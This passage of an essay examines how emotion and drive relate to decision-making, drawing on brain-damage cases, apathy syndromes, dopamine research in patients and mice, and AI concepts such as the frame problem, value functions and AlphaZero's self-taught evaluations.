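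The investment game refutes the claim that people always choose better with normal emotions. It is much weaker evidence against the guidance claim, which is about choices with limited time and knowledge. These players knew the stake, the prize and the odds, and one short calculation was enough to find the best strategy for every round. Shiv and colleagues point out that the studies in which emotion seemed to help had asked people to choose without knowing the odds. Bechara and colleagues list as an open question whether the brain handles decisions with known and unknown odds in the same way.

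### Moral dilemmas

Damage to emotion may also change what people favour without impairing their reasoning. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people with vmPFC damage on both sides. Their IQs averaged 106 and ranged from 84 to 143. Two had poor memory scores and one failed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, but as a group they had normal general intelligence. All six had weak skin conductance responses to emotional pictures. Interviews and reports from their families suggested that five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder problems.

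The researchers described 50 imaginary situations to these patients, to 12 people with other brain damage and to 12 healthy people, and asked what they would do. Eighteen situations raised no moral issue, and eleven involved harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The groups gave similar answers to both kinds. The other 21 involved more direct and upsetting actions, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar before it hit five people. The vmPFC patients were more willing than the other groups to take these actions.

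The difference came entirely from 13 of the 21 situations, in which a terrible act, such as smothering a baby, would save other people. The vmPFC patients' odds of agreeing to such acts were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. At that ratio, if 20 percent of healthy people would agree to an act, about 54 percent of the patients would. The comparison with healthy people was only just statistically significant, but the patients were more willing to act in all 13 situations.

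In the remaining eight situations, the act had no such justification. One was abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it. The vmPFC patients rejected all eight acts, as nearly everyone else did. A separate group of healthy people rated these acts about as upsetting as the ones that save lives, so the patients evidently didn't need normal emotional reactions to reject a horrifying act.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. When only the rule against harm applied, they answered like everyone else. When the two rules conflicted, horror at harming someone weighed against the act for other people. The patients more often followed the rule about saving lives, which is the utilitarian choice, meaning the one that produces the best total result.

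But in the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Koenigs had found that vmPFC patients refused unfair offers more often than other people. He and his colleagues attributed this to poorly controlled anger. The damage seems to weaken compassion and guilt while leaving people quick to take offence when treated badly.

The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, and some philosophers would share the patients' judgments, so the results don't show bad reasoning. They do show that people of ordinary intelligence endorse different acts after damage to their emotions. But a new opinion about a hypothetical boxcar is a much smaller change than a new final goal.

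### Noticing a decision and acting on it

In the moral experiment and the card game, the researchers told people that they had a choice and what the options were. Life often provides neither. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, divide a decision into five stages, which might go like this for a woman whose business partner keeps missing payments:

1. *Noticing the decision.* She realises that the missed payments call for one.
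2. *Generating options.* She could talk to him, see a lawyer or leave the business.
3. *Deliberating.* She considers what each option would involve, and at some point she stops.
4. *Evaluating.* She judges how good or bad each option is and ranks them.
5. *Acting.* She phones the lawyer.

Damasio's theory is mainly about generating options, deliberating and evaluating, the stages Linquist and Bartol call the core of a decision. They argue that his own evidence points to the first and last stages, where bodily signals may alert people to a decision or move them to carry it out. They find at least 38 different somatic marker hypotheses when they count separate claims about speed, accuracy and necessity at each stage. Bartol and Linquist (2015) report in *How do Somatic Markers Feature in Decision Making?* that other scientists have also interpreted the hypothesis in various ways.

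Their case rests largely on EVR. When Saver asked him how he would persuade a friend to watch a different television programme, he suggested switching channels, finding another set, taking turns, or getting rid of the television. Eslinger and Damasio reported that he answered moral questions without hesitation. Saver and Damasio later wrote that he needed prompting, but they gave no measurements. If EVR could do all this when someone gave him a problem, he may have struggled outside the laboratory because nobody there set problems for him.

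A neglected result of the experiment with disturbing pictures fits this idea. The patients who hadn't reacted while looking in silence responded as strongly as healthy people when they described the pictures aloud, so their bodies could still react once they had put the scene into words. Eslinger and Damasio had suggested something similar in 1985. An examiner states a test problem in a few sentences, but in life the parts of a problem arrive through different senses at different times, and a patient may never put them together.

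The idea explains EVR's rashness quite well, since he may not have noticed that his partner's offer needed careful thought, but it explains his indecision less well. Linquist and Bartol compare his damaged brain to a loose wire that sometimes fails to signal that a decision is needed and sometimes signals it needlessly. That could fit almost any behaviour, a weakness critics also find in Damasio's account. The man with the appointment book knew he had a decision to make but had trouble ending his deliberation. The moral dilemmas are also hard for the idea to explain. Koenigs and colleagues described the choice to their patients and asked only for an answer, yet the patients still answered differently. Damage to the vmPFC therefore seems to affect evaluation as well.

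Bodily signals could still help people notice when they need to make a decision. The studies of autonomic failure and spinal injury can't rule this out, because the four-deck game told patients when to choose. Linquist and Bartol propose giving people an absorbing task in which they must occasionally stop to think without being prompted, and checking whether a bodily response comes just before they stop. People with autonomic failure would be obvious candidates for this test. If they stopped at the right moments as often as anyone else, that would rule out one of the more plausible remaining forms of the body claim.

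There is less evidence about acting on decisions, but EVR's case is striking. Eslinger and Damasio wrote that he was "not spontaneously motivated for action". When he woke up, he didn't seem to move automatically into washing and eating, let alone going to work, as if he "forgot to remember" his goals. The card game wouldn't reveal this problem, because players turn cards when the experimenter tells them to. Linquist and Bartol suggest letting people choose something and then giving them the opportunity not to follow through.

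## Patients and animals that lose drive but keep their abilities

EVR had trouble starting his day, but he still left his job, went into business and married again. People with damage deeper in the brain may start almost nothing. Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, retells the case of a 19-year-old woman in Corsica whose parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning for a short rest. They found her in exactly the same place after sunset. Another time she lay down under an umbrella on the beach and got badly sunburnt because she stayed where she was as the shade moved away.

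Carbon monoxide had damaged her *basal ganglia*, structures deep in the brain that help people start and organise movements. She wasn't paralysed. Ali-Chérif and colleagues, who reported her case in 1984, wrote that such patients acted only when someone asked or told them to, but then did the task correctly. They tended to stop once nobody was urging them on.

Neurologists call this condition *auto-activation deficit*, athymhormia or psychic akinesia. It is something like a test of the motive claim, which Hume defended mainly with everyday examples. If action requires a motive as well as ability, a person who lost the motive but kept the ability should do nothing.

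### People with nothing on their minds

Dominique Laplane's group in Paris reported two such patients in the early 1980s, one with brain damage from a wasp sting and the other with brain damage from carbon monoxide. The first was completely inactive, though not weak, and his mind seemed empty, yet his intellect was surprisingly intact. In 1989, Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight people with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual function.

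Habib and his colleague Michel Poncet saw two men whose tiny strokes had damaged the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of the brain. One was a 64-year-old retired police officer. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without it, and he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. He said he had no thoughts and felt neither sad nor anxious.

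The other was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening and good food. During seven years of appointments, he never started a conversation. He sat silent and motionless in front of the neurologist until he heard the first question, then gave a short, sensible answer. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.

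Depression doesn't explain this well, since depressed people usually feel sad and brood on negative thoughts. Lost intelligence doesn't explain it either. The police officer's test results were normal, apart from moderate problems on two tests of frontal lobe function. The professor still functioned at a high intellectual level and had a perfect memory, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, failing to find even the first rule in 50 attempts, whereas EVR had passed that test despite his severe problems in daily life.

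So calling the test scores "normal" is slightly too generous. The professor's one failure, on the sorting test, may also be part of his main problem, because that test requires people to think up rules and try them out, while most tests give people a definite question to answer. Still, an examiner sets every test and waits for the answers, so the scores measure what these men could do when someone else got them started, rather than what they did on an ordinary day at home.

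Some patients did act without being prompted. One of Laplane's patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until he reached a multiple of nine. Habib regards such compulsions as inessential to the condition, but they show that it doesn't always remove every internal urge. A person can apparently lose the drive to eat but keep or acquire a drive to count, even when the counting has no identifiable purpose.

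### Are drive and thinking separate?

Several circuits run from the frontal lobes through the basal ganglia and the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and back. Habib's explanation, which he calls speculative, involves three of them. One handles movement, another handles thought, and the third, the limbic loop, turns signals from the amygdala about what is rewarding or threatening into a push to act. He compares the three to gears, with the limbic one driving the others. If it fails, the other two can still work, but only when something outside the person sets them going.

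On this model, damage at any point in the limbic loop should have much the same effect, provided it interrupts the loop on both sides of the brain. Habib cites patients with damage to the caudate on one side and the globus pallidus on the other, and a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus. The salesman's memory and reasoning were poor at first but recovered over 12 months, while his drive did not.

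A patient known as LD showed roughly the opposite pattern. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed this 26-year-old kitchen worker for three years after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. When he came out of his coma, he spoke and acted only when someone prompted him, and he described his mind as completely empty. Three years later, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 percent. He was choosing films, going shopping and dreaming again. But his memory and planning had hardly improved, and he still needed other people's help with complicated tasks.

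The salesman recovered his thinking but not his drive, while LD recovered much of his drive but not his thinking. This suggests that drive and thinking are separate, but the evidence isn't conclusive because it comes from only two men and LD's injury was widespread. The condition is also uncommon after basal ganglia damage. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (Bhatia and Marsden, 1994) collected published cases and found a marked loss of initiative in only 28 percent of people with caudate damage and 10 percent of those with damage to the neighbouring lentiform nuclei, which include the globus pallidus.

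### Squeezing for money

A person might fail to act because nothing seems worth having, or because things seem worth having but this doesn't affect what they do. *Disconnecting force from money* tried to distinguish these explanations in 13 patients with auto-activation deficit. In one task, the researchers told the patients how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In the other, the patients could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers measured skin conductance to gauge the patients' reactions to the money, and compared the patients with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who weren't taking medication.

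The two groups followed the instructions equally well, and their skin responses to the money did not differ. The people with Parkinson's squeezed harder for larger sums, but the patients with auto-activation deficit did not, even though they could squeeze hard and their bodies seemed to respond to the amount at stake.

These patients seem to have kept much of a motivational system's ranking of outcomes but lost the link between that ranking and action. They are probably the nearest real equivalent of the being Korsgaard imagined, who knows the means to her ends but isn't moved to take them. Finlay would reply that someone with no inclination to squeeze for the money does not want it, even if their skin responds to it. The disagreement is partly about the word "want", but the experiment gives both sides a more definite case to argue about than a thought experiment does.

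The result also casts some doubt on the idea that a bodily reaction is enough to guide a choice. However, similar skin responses in two small groups of patients don't prove that either group valued the money normally, because sweating shows only that something has aroused a person, and people with Parkinson's are often apathetic too.

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes one patient in more detail. KD was an outgoing man of 41 until strokes damaged both sides of his globus pallidus. He then lost his job and couldn't rouse himself to claim unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving flat he never set up his stereo because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most days at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. His IQ was normal, and he wasn't depressed.

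In the main experiment, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green, and then had to move his eyes to a target as fast as possible. The reward shrank quickly after the light turned green:

reward in pence = 150 × e<sup>−t/100</sup>

Here *t* is the time since green in milliseconds. Someone who waits for green and takes 280 milliseconds to react earns about 9p. Someone who guesses when green will come and moves 63 milliseconds after it earns about 80p. The fine for moving before green is only 10p, so guessing earns more on average than waiting, even if half the guesses are too early.

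Healthy people moved early on 42 percent of trials, and about half of those moves were too early. KD moved early on 8 percent. In a second task, healthy people moved their eyes slightly faster towards a side that paid money than towards one that didn't, while KD took the same time for both sides.

KD began to guess an hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, a chemical messenger. His early moves rose from 14 percent in the first hundred trials to 43 percent in the last. Practice is unlikely to explain this, because he had shown no sign of learning in his first session. Longer treatment with levodopa moderately reduced his apathy. Ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors, worked better, and he became more motivated and sociable.

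Adam and colleagues describe KD as insensitive to reward, but they measured his eye movements, not how he felt about the money. He may have had the same disconnection as the patients tested with the hand grip. Dopamine treatment doesn't help every patient. LD took up to 750 milligrams of levodopa a day, and his doctors saw no change.

### Ordinary apathy

Auto-activation deficit is rare, but milder apathy is common. *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects*, a 2025 study, describes apathy as a reduced willingness to make an effort for a reward. It reports that apathy affects 40 percent of people with Parkinson's disease, 61 percent of those with traumatic brain injury and up to 72 percent of those with frontotemporal dementia. Healthy people also vary a good deal in how apathetic they are.

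*Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a 2026 review, gives an everyday example of such a decision. For the same price, a person can walk 15 minutes up a steep hill to a delicious lunch or 15 minutes along a flat road to an average one. Someone who takes the flat road might care less about food or mind the hill more, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone. The review treats apathy as closely related to anhedonia, a loss of pleasure, but distinct from it.

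Recent work on Parkinson's disease also suggests that Habib's single loop is too simple. *The Correlation Between Apathy and the Efficacy of Rehabilitation* (2026) describes one theory in which apathy can affect starting an action, keeping it going, or learning from its results. It also cites an experiment in which apathetic patients had less activity in the left vmPFC when making decisions about value. If that is right, the problems of acting on a choice and evaluating the options, which seemed different in EVR and the professor, may overlap in the brain.

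### Mice that starve beside food

Strokes and poisonings destroy many kinds of cells. In 1995 Zhou and Palmiter instead removed a single chemical, dopamine, from mice. As they report in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, they switched off a gene that mice need to make dopamine, then restored it only in the cells that make noradrenaline, a related messenger.

The mice were born in the expected numbers, but after a few weeks they barely moved and stopped feeding. Without treatment, such mice starve to death at three to four weeks old. When Zhou and Palmiter injected them with levodopa, they became more active than normal mice within minutes and ate more. With regular injections, they grew almost normally. The cells that would have released dopamine looked normal and had made their usual connections. The circuits for feeding had therefore developed without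 dopamine, but the mice barely used them until they had it.

*Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that raising dopamine in the striatum to 10 percent of its normal level is enough to restore normal feeding. The striatum is the part of the basal ganglia that includes the caudate.

*A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004) provides some evidence that these mice can detect that they need food. When the researchers used insulin to lower the animals' blood sugar, the bodies of the dopamine-deficient mice took the usual steps to raise it again. Normal mice also started to eat, but the dopamine-deficient mice did not.

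The mice may have trouble with the act of eating as well as with wanting to eat, though. Fujita and colleagues (2017), in *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, kept mice like these alive with levodopa until they were adults, then stopped the injections and filmed them. Even after 72 hours, the mice went to their food about as often as normal mice and kept their mouths on it for about as long. But they swallowed less and lost weight. The mice struggled with hard pellets, so the researchers had to give them a soft gel. Fujita and colleagues conclude that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat.

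This weakens the popular picture of a healthy mouse that starves because it doesn't care. Movement also depends on dopamine, as Parkinson's disease shows, so the starving mice probably had trouble moving as well as a lack of motivation. Adult mice that grew up with dopamine may also have learned habits that the young ones never acquired. The same laboratory had found that mice without dopamine for 72 hours were sluggish in their own cages but hyperactive in a new one. This loosely resembles the patients who sit still until someone prompts them, although running around a new cage takes little skill.

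### Wanting without liking, and liking without wanting

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed that an animal can ignore food that still gives it pleasure. In a 1998 study, they destroyed almost all the dopamine supply to the striatum in a group of rats. The rats stopped eating, and the researchers had to feed them by tube. But when the researchers ran liquids straight into the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips at sugar and gaped at bitter quinine, just as healthy rats do.

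Berridge and Robinson therefore distinguish *liking*, the pleasure reaction to a reward, from *wanting*, the motivation to pursue it. They argue that dopamine mostly serves wanting. *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson’s Disease* describes such findings as a strong challenge to the older view that dopamine produces the pleasure of eating. It adds that dopamine-deficient mice still clearly prefer sugar solution to water.

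A rat can lick its lips without consciously enjoying anything, so the experiment measures a reaction that may not involve a feeling. The human patients also fit the distinction between liking and wanting imperfectly. The police officer had apparently lost his preferences between foods as well as his urge to eat, and the professor said he did things without "any liking or enthusiasm". Still, the rats show that an animal can react to sugar as a good thing and do nothing to get it. Philosophers who explain action by the prospect of pleasure, as Hume often did, need another factor to explain why that prospect sometimes doesn't lead to action.

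Berridge and Robinson also apply the distinction to addiction. They propose that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive, so the sight of a syringe or a bar triggers stronger and stronger wanting, even if the person enjoys the drug no more than before, or enjoys it less.

### Drugs that strengthen a drive

Ropinirole, the drug that helped KD, is a *dopamine agonist*, which means it imitates dopamine. Doctors mostly prescribe such drugs for Parkinson's disease, and some patients who take them start gambling, shopping, overeating or seeking sex compulsively. In 2010, Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. About 17 percent of those taking a dopamine agonist had at least one of these problems, compared with about 7 percent of those who weren't. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's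 disease*, a 2026 study, notes that patients tend to underreport the problem.

A difference between users and non-users could have other causes, such as age. Stronger evidence comes from a study by Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues, described in The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*. They followed 411 patients, about 45 percent of whom developed an impulse control disorder within five years. The risk rose with the dose and length of treatment, and the problems gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drug.

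The new urges can be very specific. Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026), in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, mention patients who gave away money so recklessly that it damaged their finances. One man maimed and killed dozens of cats after starting ropinirole, and stopped when he came off it. A patient on a similar drug adopted cats and then felt an uncontrollable urge to kill them, which distressed and confused him. Other patients sort objects or take them apart for hours. They don't seem to find this rewarding, but they get anxious or irritable if someone interrupts them.

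The drug changes these patients' drives and leaves their general ability largely intact. A man who hides his gambling from his family is still planning and predicting what they will notice. But Scanferla and Djamshidian also report that these patients tend to decide hastily, have trouble stopping themselves and give unusual weight to immediate rewards. Some of their practical intelligence is therefore impaired, at least when the new urge is involved.

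The drug also doesn't give patients arbitrary goals. Many of these compulsions may grow out of habits and hobbies the patient already had, and things like food, sex and money attract most people anyway. In the man who was horrified by his urge to kill cats, the drug had made a drive strong enough to compete with everything else he cared about, but he presumably hadn't adopted the cats' deaths as a final goal.

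### Does a prompted patient still have motives?

The patients who lose their drive support the motive claim, but none of them is known to have lost every motive. A request would not move someone who was indifferent to everything, including whether he answered. When the professor replied to the neurologist's question, he may have been acting on a remaining wish to be polite. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* supports this suspicion, noting that patients who have trouble starting things often know what they want to do and talk about their plans.

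A defender of the motive claim can accept all this by saying that prompted patients act because some weak motives survive. But any action could then count as proof of a hidden motive, as with Hume's calm passions. One way to avoid this, suggested by the hand-grip experiment, is to vary one possible motive at a time. The patients' grip changed when the instruction changed but not when the prize did, so the amount of money wasn't what made them squeeze.

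Answering a question may be so habitual that it needs no wish to comply. Something in the patient still has to turn the request into speech, and the minimal definition counts that as part of a motivational system. But that definition is broad enough to include a thermostat's switch. It is more informative that, in people and probably in other mammals, the part that starts action can fail while most of the abilities it serves survive.

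The professor is harder to classify. He got up because he thought he ought to, and he told the neurologist, "I only eat by principle." Nagel might say that a belief alone moved him. Sinhababu identifies desires by their links with pleasure, dread and attention. The professor showed few of these signs, and he never seemed bored or anxious. A Humean can say that a faint desire to stay alive or do his duty had survived, and that he did so little because it was faint. Both readings are plausible, but the case casts doubt on the idea that every action needs a strongly felt motive.

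Prompting from other people can only partly replace drive. Habib notes that even strong encouragement sometimes fails. When it works, the patient can use a great deal of ability, much as a language model can when it acts on a written request. But the person who gives the prompt also has to decide what is worth doing. Every morning the salesman stayed in bed until someone encouraged him to get up and dress. Once dressed, he went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day, unless someone thought of something else for him to do.

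## Emotion as a shortcut through too many options, and its counterpart in game-playing programs

Whoever got the salesman out of his armchair had to pick one suggestion from the thousands of things he could have done that afternoon. People make choices like this all day and hardly notice. Some philosophers think emotion makes these choices possible, and their argument depends as much on the number of options as on evidence from patients.

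Suppose a plan has eight steps, with ten options at each. That makes 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, possible plans, and someone who took a second to assess each one would need more than three years. If she looked only two steps ahead and estimated how things would go from there, she could make the 100 estimates in under two minutes. Or if something ruled out seven of the ten options at every step before she considered them, she could assess the remaining 6,561 plans in just under two hours. An agent with limited time needs shortcuts like these, so the dispute is about whether they have to be emotions.

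### Knowing what to ignore

The frame problem began as a technical difficulty in AI, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. If a robot paints a box red, a program that reasons by logic can work out that the box is now red. But it can't deduce that the box is still in the same place and the door is still shut unless someone adds those facts, and there are far too many to add. Ransom writes in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* that programmers now have good ways of handling this in narrow settings. Philosophers broadened it into the problem of relevance that de Sousa tried to solve.

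De Sousa's version concerns memory. We need to avoid retrieving irrelevant facts, but how can we know that a fact is irrelevant before we retrieve it? Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, gives three reasons why reasoning can't do this sorting by itself. A person knows too many facts to check each one. Even if she could check them all, she wouldn't have time to do so when facing a mugger. And the facts she knows imply endless further conclusions, which she could never finish checking.

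De Sousa thinks emotions solve the problem by imitating perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even after you measure them, because vision ignores what you know. A system that ignores most of what you know can work fast. Majeed accepts that this insulation saves time and effort but denies that it is essential. In an example he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot beside a ticking bomb wastes its time considering everything it knows. But to escape, the robot has to use some of that knowledge, such as where the exits are. Majeed thinks that emotions help mainly by marking things as good or bad, which draws attention to them, and that they can do this whether or not they ignore a person's beliefs.

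### Simon's interrupts

Twenty years before de Sousa's book, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, explained how a machine could switch from thinking about one thing to another. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had complained that computer programs pursued one goal at a time and had nothing like emotion. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) replied that neither limitation was inherent in such programs.

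Simon lists four ways a program can end a search, such as one for a chess move. It can stop when it finds checkmate, or when it finds a move that is good enough, such as one that wins a pawn. It can also stop when its time runs out and take the best move so far, or give up when it has tried all its methods. Simon calls the last two rules impatience and discouragement, but neither requires a feeling. The impatience rule would have cut most of the half hour that Damasio's patient spent over his appointment book. Damasio thinks other people stop because going on would feel silly, but a timer could have had the same effect. It is harder to know how long to spend on a question, since two minutes is plenty for choosing an appointment but far too little for deciding on a business partnership.

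A machine that does one thing at a time can still serve many goals by putting them in a queue or by looking for an action that meets several conditions at once. In Simon's example, a gentleman at dinner satisfies his hunger while wearing a dinner jacket, using a knife and fork, and eating beef that somebody has paid for and cooked. Simon says none of this needs a special mechanism for emotion.

A queue fails when something can't wait, so Simon adds a second process that runs alongside the main task and can interrupt it. A loud noise or an alarming memory can trigger this process, and hunger does so once it passes a threshold. Simon identifies much of what we call emotion with this interruption and the new goals that replace the old ones. *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* (2021) proposes instead that emotions are constantly changing weights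 that divide an agent's time between its goals.

Simon's theory supports the guidance claim but goes against the body claim. He thinks the pounding heart is a result of the interruption, not its cause, and he cites animals that still behaved emotionally after researchers destroyed most of the connections between the brain and the autonomic nervous system. He also expects emotion to fade as skill grows. A novice cyclist trying to talk keeps breaking off in alarm to look at the road, while an experienced one can talk and steer at the same time. If Simon is right, a more capable agent might need fewer interruptions, at least in situations it knows well.

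However, the theory doesn't explain what determines which noises and memories count as urgent, and Ransom says that Simon's proposal doesn't deal directly with the frame problem.

### Why robots might have emotions without needing them

*Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) developed Simon's idea. It described minds with many motives, in which fulfilling or frustrating one motive can disturb the processes that serve another. Readers often take the paper to argue that intelligent machines need emotions. For instance, *Emotions* (Ventura, 2009) cites it as a case for "the need of emotional mechanisms in artificial agents".

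In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) rejects that reading. He and Croucher had argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs something like an alarm, which has to react quickly and so can't be very intelligent. Any machine with such an alarm could get into emotional states, because the alarm will sometimes disrupt what the machine is doing, but that disruption is a side effect the machine doesn't need.

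Sloman accepts that intelligence needs goals and preferences. But he thinks intelligence does not need emotion, if "emotion" means a state in which one part of the mind disrupts another.

The alarm doesn't have to involve a body either. In *Emotions*, an earlier online post, Sloman (1990) wrote that nausea would require human physiology or a simulation of it, but that excitement at an approaching mathematical discovery, and disappointment when the proof fails, could occur in "a pretty well disembodied intelligence". To feel those emotions, he wrote, the intelligence would also need mechanisms for monitoring itself. Sloman did not test this claim about design, but it shows how someone can take emotion in machines seriously and still reject the claim that emotion requires a body.

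### Evans's search hypothesis

The philosopher Dylan Evans made de Sousa's idea more definite. According to Majeed, Evans thinks that calling it the frame problem only confuses matters. Evans pictures a decision as a tree that branches first into the available actions, then into their consequences, then into the consequences of those, and so on without end. Anyone searching such a tree needs a *strategy* for choosing which branch to explore next and a *test* for deciding when a branch is good enough to accept or bad enough to drop, and Evans's *search hypothesis* is that emotions supply both.

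Computer scientists had faced the same branching tree of options much earlier. Seager connects the frame problem with the General Problem Solver, an early AI program that could solve logic and chess puzzles. The number of possible sequences of steps soon grew too large for it, so it used rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches. But these rules only work if the program can identify which branches are unpromising.

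Ransom thinks Evans explains how emotions test a plan better than how they guide the choice of which plans to consider. Dread can make someone drop a plan once she has pictured how it ends. But for emotion to guide which plan she pictures first, she would need a feeling about it *before* she had thought through its consequences. That is possible only if she has met a similar plan before and the feeling has become attached to the plan itself.

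Ransom's main objection is that emotions already depend on context. Having no milk at home matters to someone in a supermarket, but not if she is about to go on holiday or an earthquake has just started. A knife is useful when she is making supper but threatening when a stranger is holding it. Darwin noticed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, although neither soup nor beards usually are. Ransom concludes that a person must recognise the situation before the right emotion can arise, so emotion can't be how she recognises it. A rabbit may flee from every hawk without considering the context, but few things are as consistently bad for people as hawks are for rabbits.

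Ransom allows that once someone knows what situation she is in, emotions can help her narrow the options, as can habits, knowledge and lack of money. She can rule out commuting by private helicopter without any emotion, for example, because she can't afford it. People's choices also go against their feelings quite often, as when they pay to be frightened by horror films or turn down cigarettes they would enjoy.

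The objection about context may be too strong. It assumes that a system must recognize a situation before evaluating it, but a system could learn to evaluate the whole situation at once. A knight in chess is strong in one position and useless in another, and a program can learn to score the whole position without first classifying it. But in chess, all the relevant facts are on the board's 64 squares. Ransom's problem remains for an agent that has to find out which facts to look at.

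### What a value function is

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a precise counterpart to the quick estimate after two steps. A *value function* gives each situation a number, which estimates how much reward will follow from it. The numbers should satisfy this equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here *s* is the present situation and V(s) is its value. The next step brings a reward *r*, which may be zero, and leads to a new situation *s′*, whose value is V(s′). The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over everything that might happen next, given how the agent usually behaves. So the value of a situation is the average reward from the next step plus the average value of the situation that follows, slightly reduced by γ.

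Suppose that when Alea goes to buy eggs, the shop has them four times out of five. She receives a reward of 10 for getting them and no other reward during or after the trip, with γ = 0.9.

| Situation | What happens next | Value |
|---|---|---|
| In the shop | 80% chance of eggs | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| In the street | She reaches the shop | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| At home | She goes out into the street | 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48 |

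If she could make toast at once for a reward of 5, she should still go out, because 6.48 is more than 5. With these numbers she can decide at her front door without imagining the trip. If the shop had eggs only half the time, the three values would fall to 5, 4.5 and 4.05, and she should have the toast.

A program can learn such values from experience. Suppose all three start at zero, and after each step the program moves its old estimate halfway towards the reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next situation. On the first trip it finds eggs, and the value of the shop rises to 5. On the second trip, the value of the street rises to 2.25 because it leads to the shop, which now has a value. On the third, the value of home rises to about 1. The program can now use the street's value to choose to leave home, even though the reward comes only in the shop.

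A somatic marker plays much the same role in Damasio's theory, since in both cases a past outcome changes how the agent rates the steps that lead to it. The equation doesn't refer to a body, but it does need a source of rewards, and that source determines which steps get high values.

### AlphaZero and antichess

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. The program learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games and no advice about what the pieces are worth. Its only reward came at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

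AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result. The probabilities work as Evans's search strategy by directing the search toward promising moves. The program searches ahead along the likely moves, scores the positions it reaches, and uses those scores to decide where to search next. After each game, it adjusts the network so that its values come closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to those the search produced.

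In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. Stockfish also used quick evaluations, which programmers had largely designed by hand, so the match doesn't test whether a program needs them. But it suggests that better evaluations can make up for searching far fewer positions, and AlphaZero learned its evaluations without a body or hunger.

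In losing chess, also called antichess, the aim is instead to get rid of one's own pieces. Captures are compulsory, and the king is an ordinary piece that the opponent can take. A good chess program with its scores reversed would play antichess badly, because the opponent is trying to lose pieces too, and a player who gives away the wrong pawn may have to spend the next ten moves capturing. White's two most popular opening moves in ordinary chess, which push the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, both lose by force in antichess. In 2016 the mathematician Mark Watkins completed a computer proof that White wins by pushing the king's pawn *one* square.

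The same procedure can teach a program to evaluate antichess positions. Programmers change the rules and the winning condition, then let the program play itself again. MultiAra, a later program based on AlphaZero's design, learned antichess and several other variants. Simon had made a similar point about 1960s chess programs, which chose moves by criteria such as protecting pieces and controlling the centre. He saw no reason why programmers could not add others, even aesthetic ones.

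This is a problem for Heylighen's argument that an agent with a single measure of success would have too many possibilities to handle. AlphaZero has a single measure, and it can handle the possibilities because training gives it thousands of smaller evaluations that serve that measure. An antichess program gets a different set of evaluations for the opposite aim. People can do something similar, as the card players did when Wright and colleagues told them to lose money.

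A critic can still say that both games use the same small board. The comparison shows that needing shortcuts doesn't by itself tie a system to one final goal, but not that training would work equally well for every goal in the open world, where a program can't play millions of practice games.

### Sutskever's comparison

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) about a brain-damaged man who stopped feeling any emotion. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Patel asked what in machine learning corresponds to emotion. Sutskever answered that emotion "should be some kind of a value function thing", though he didn't think the analogy was great.

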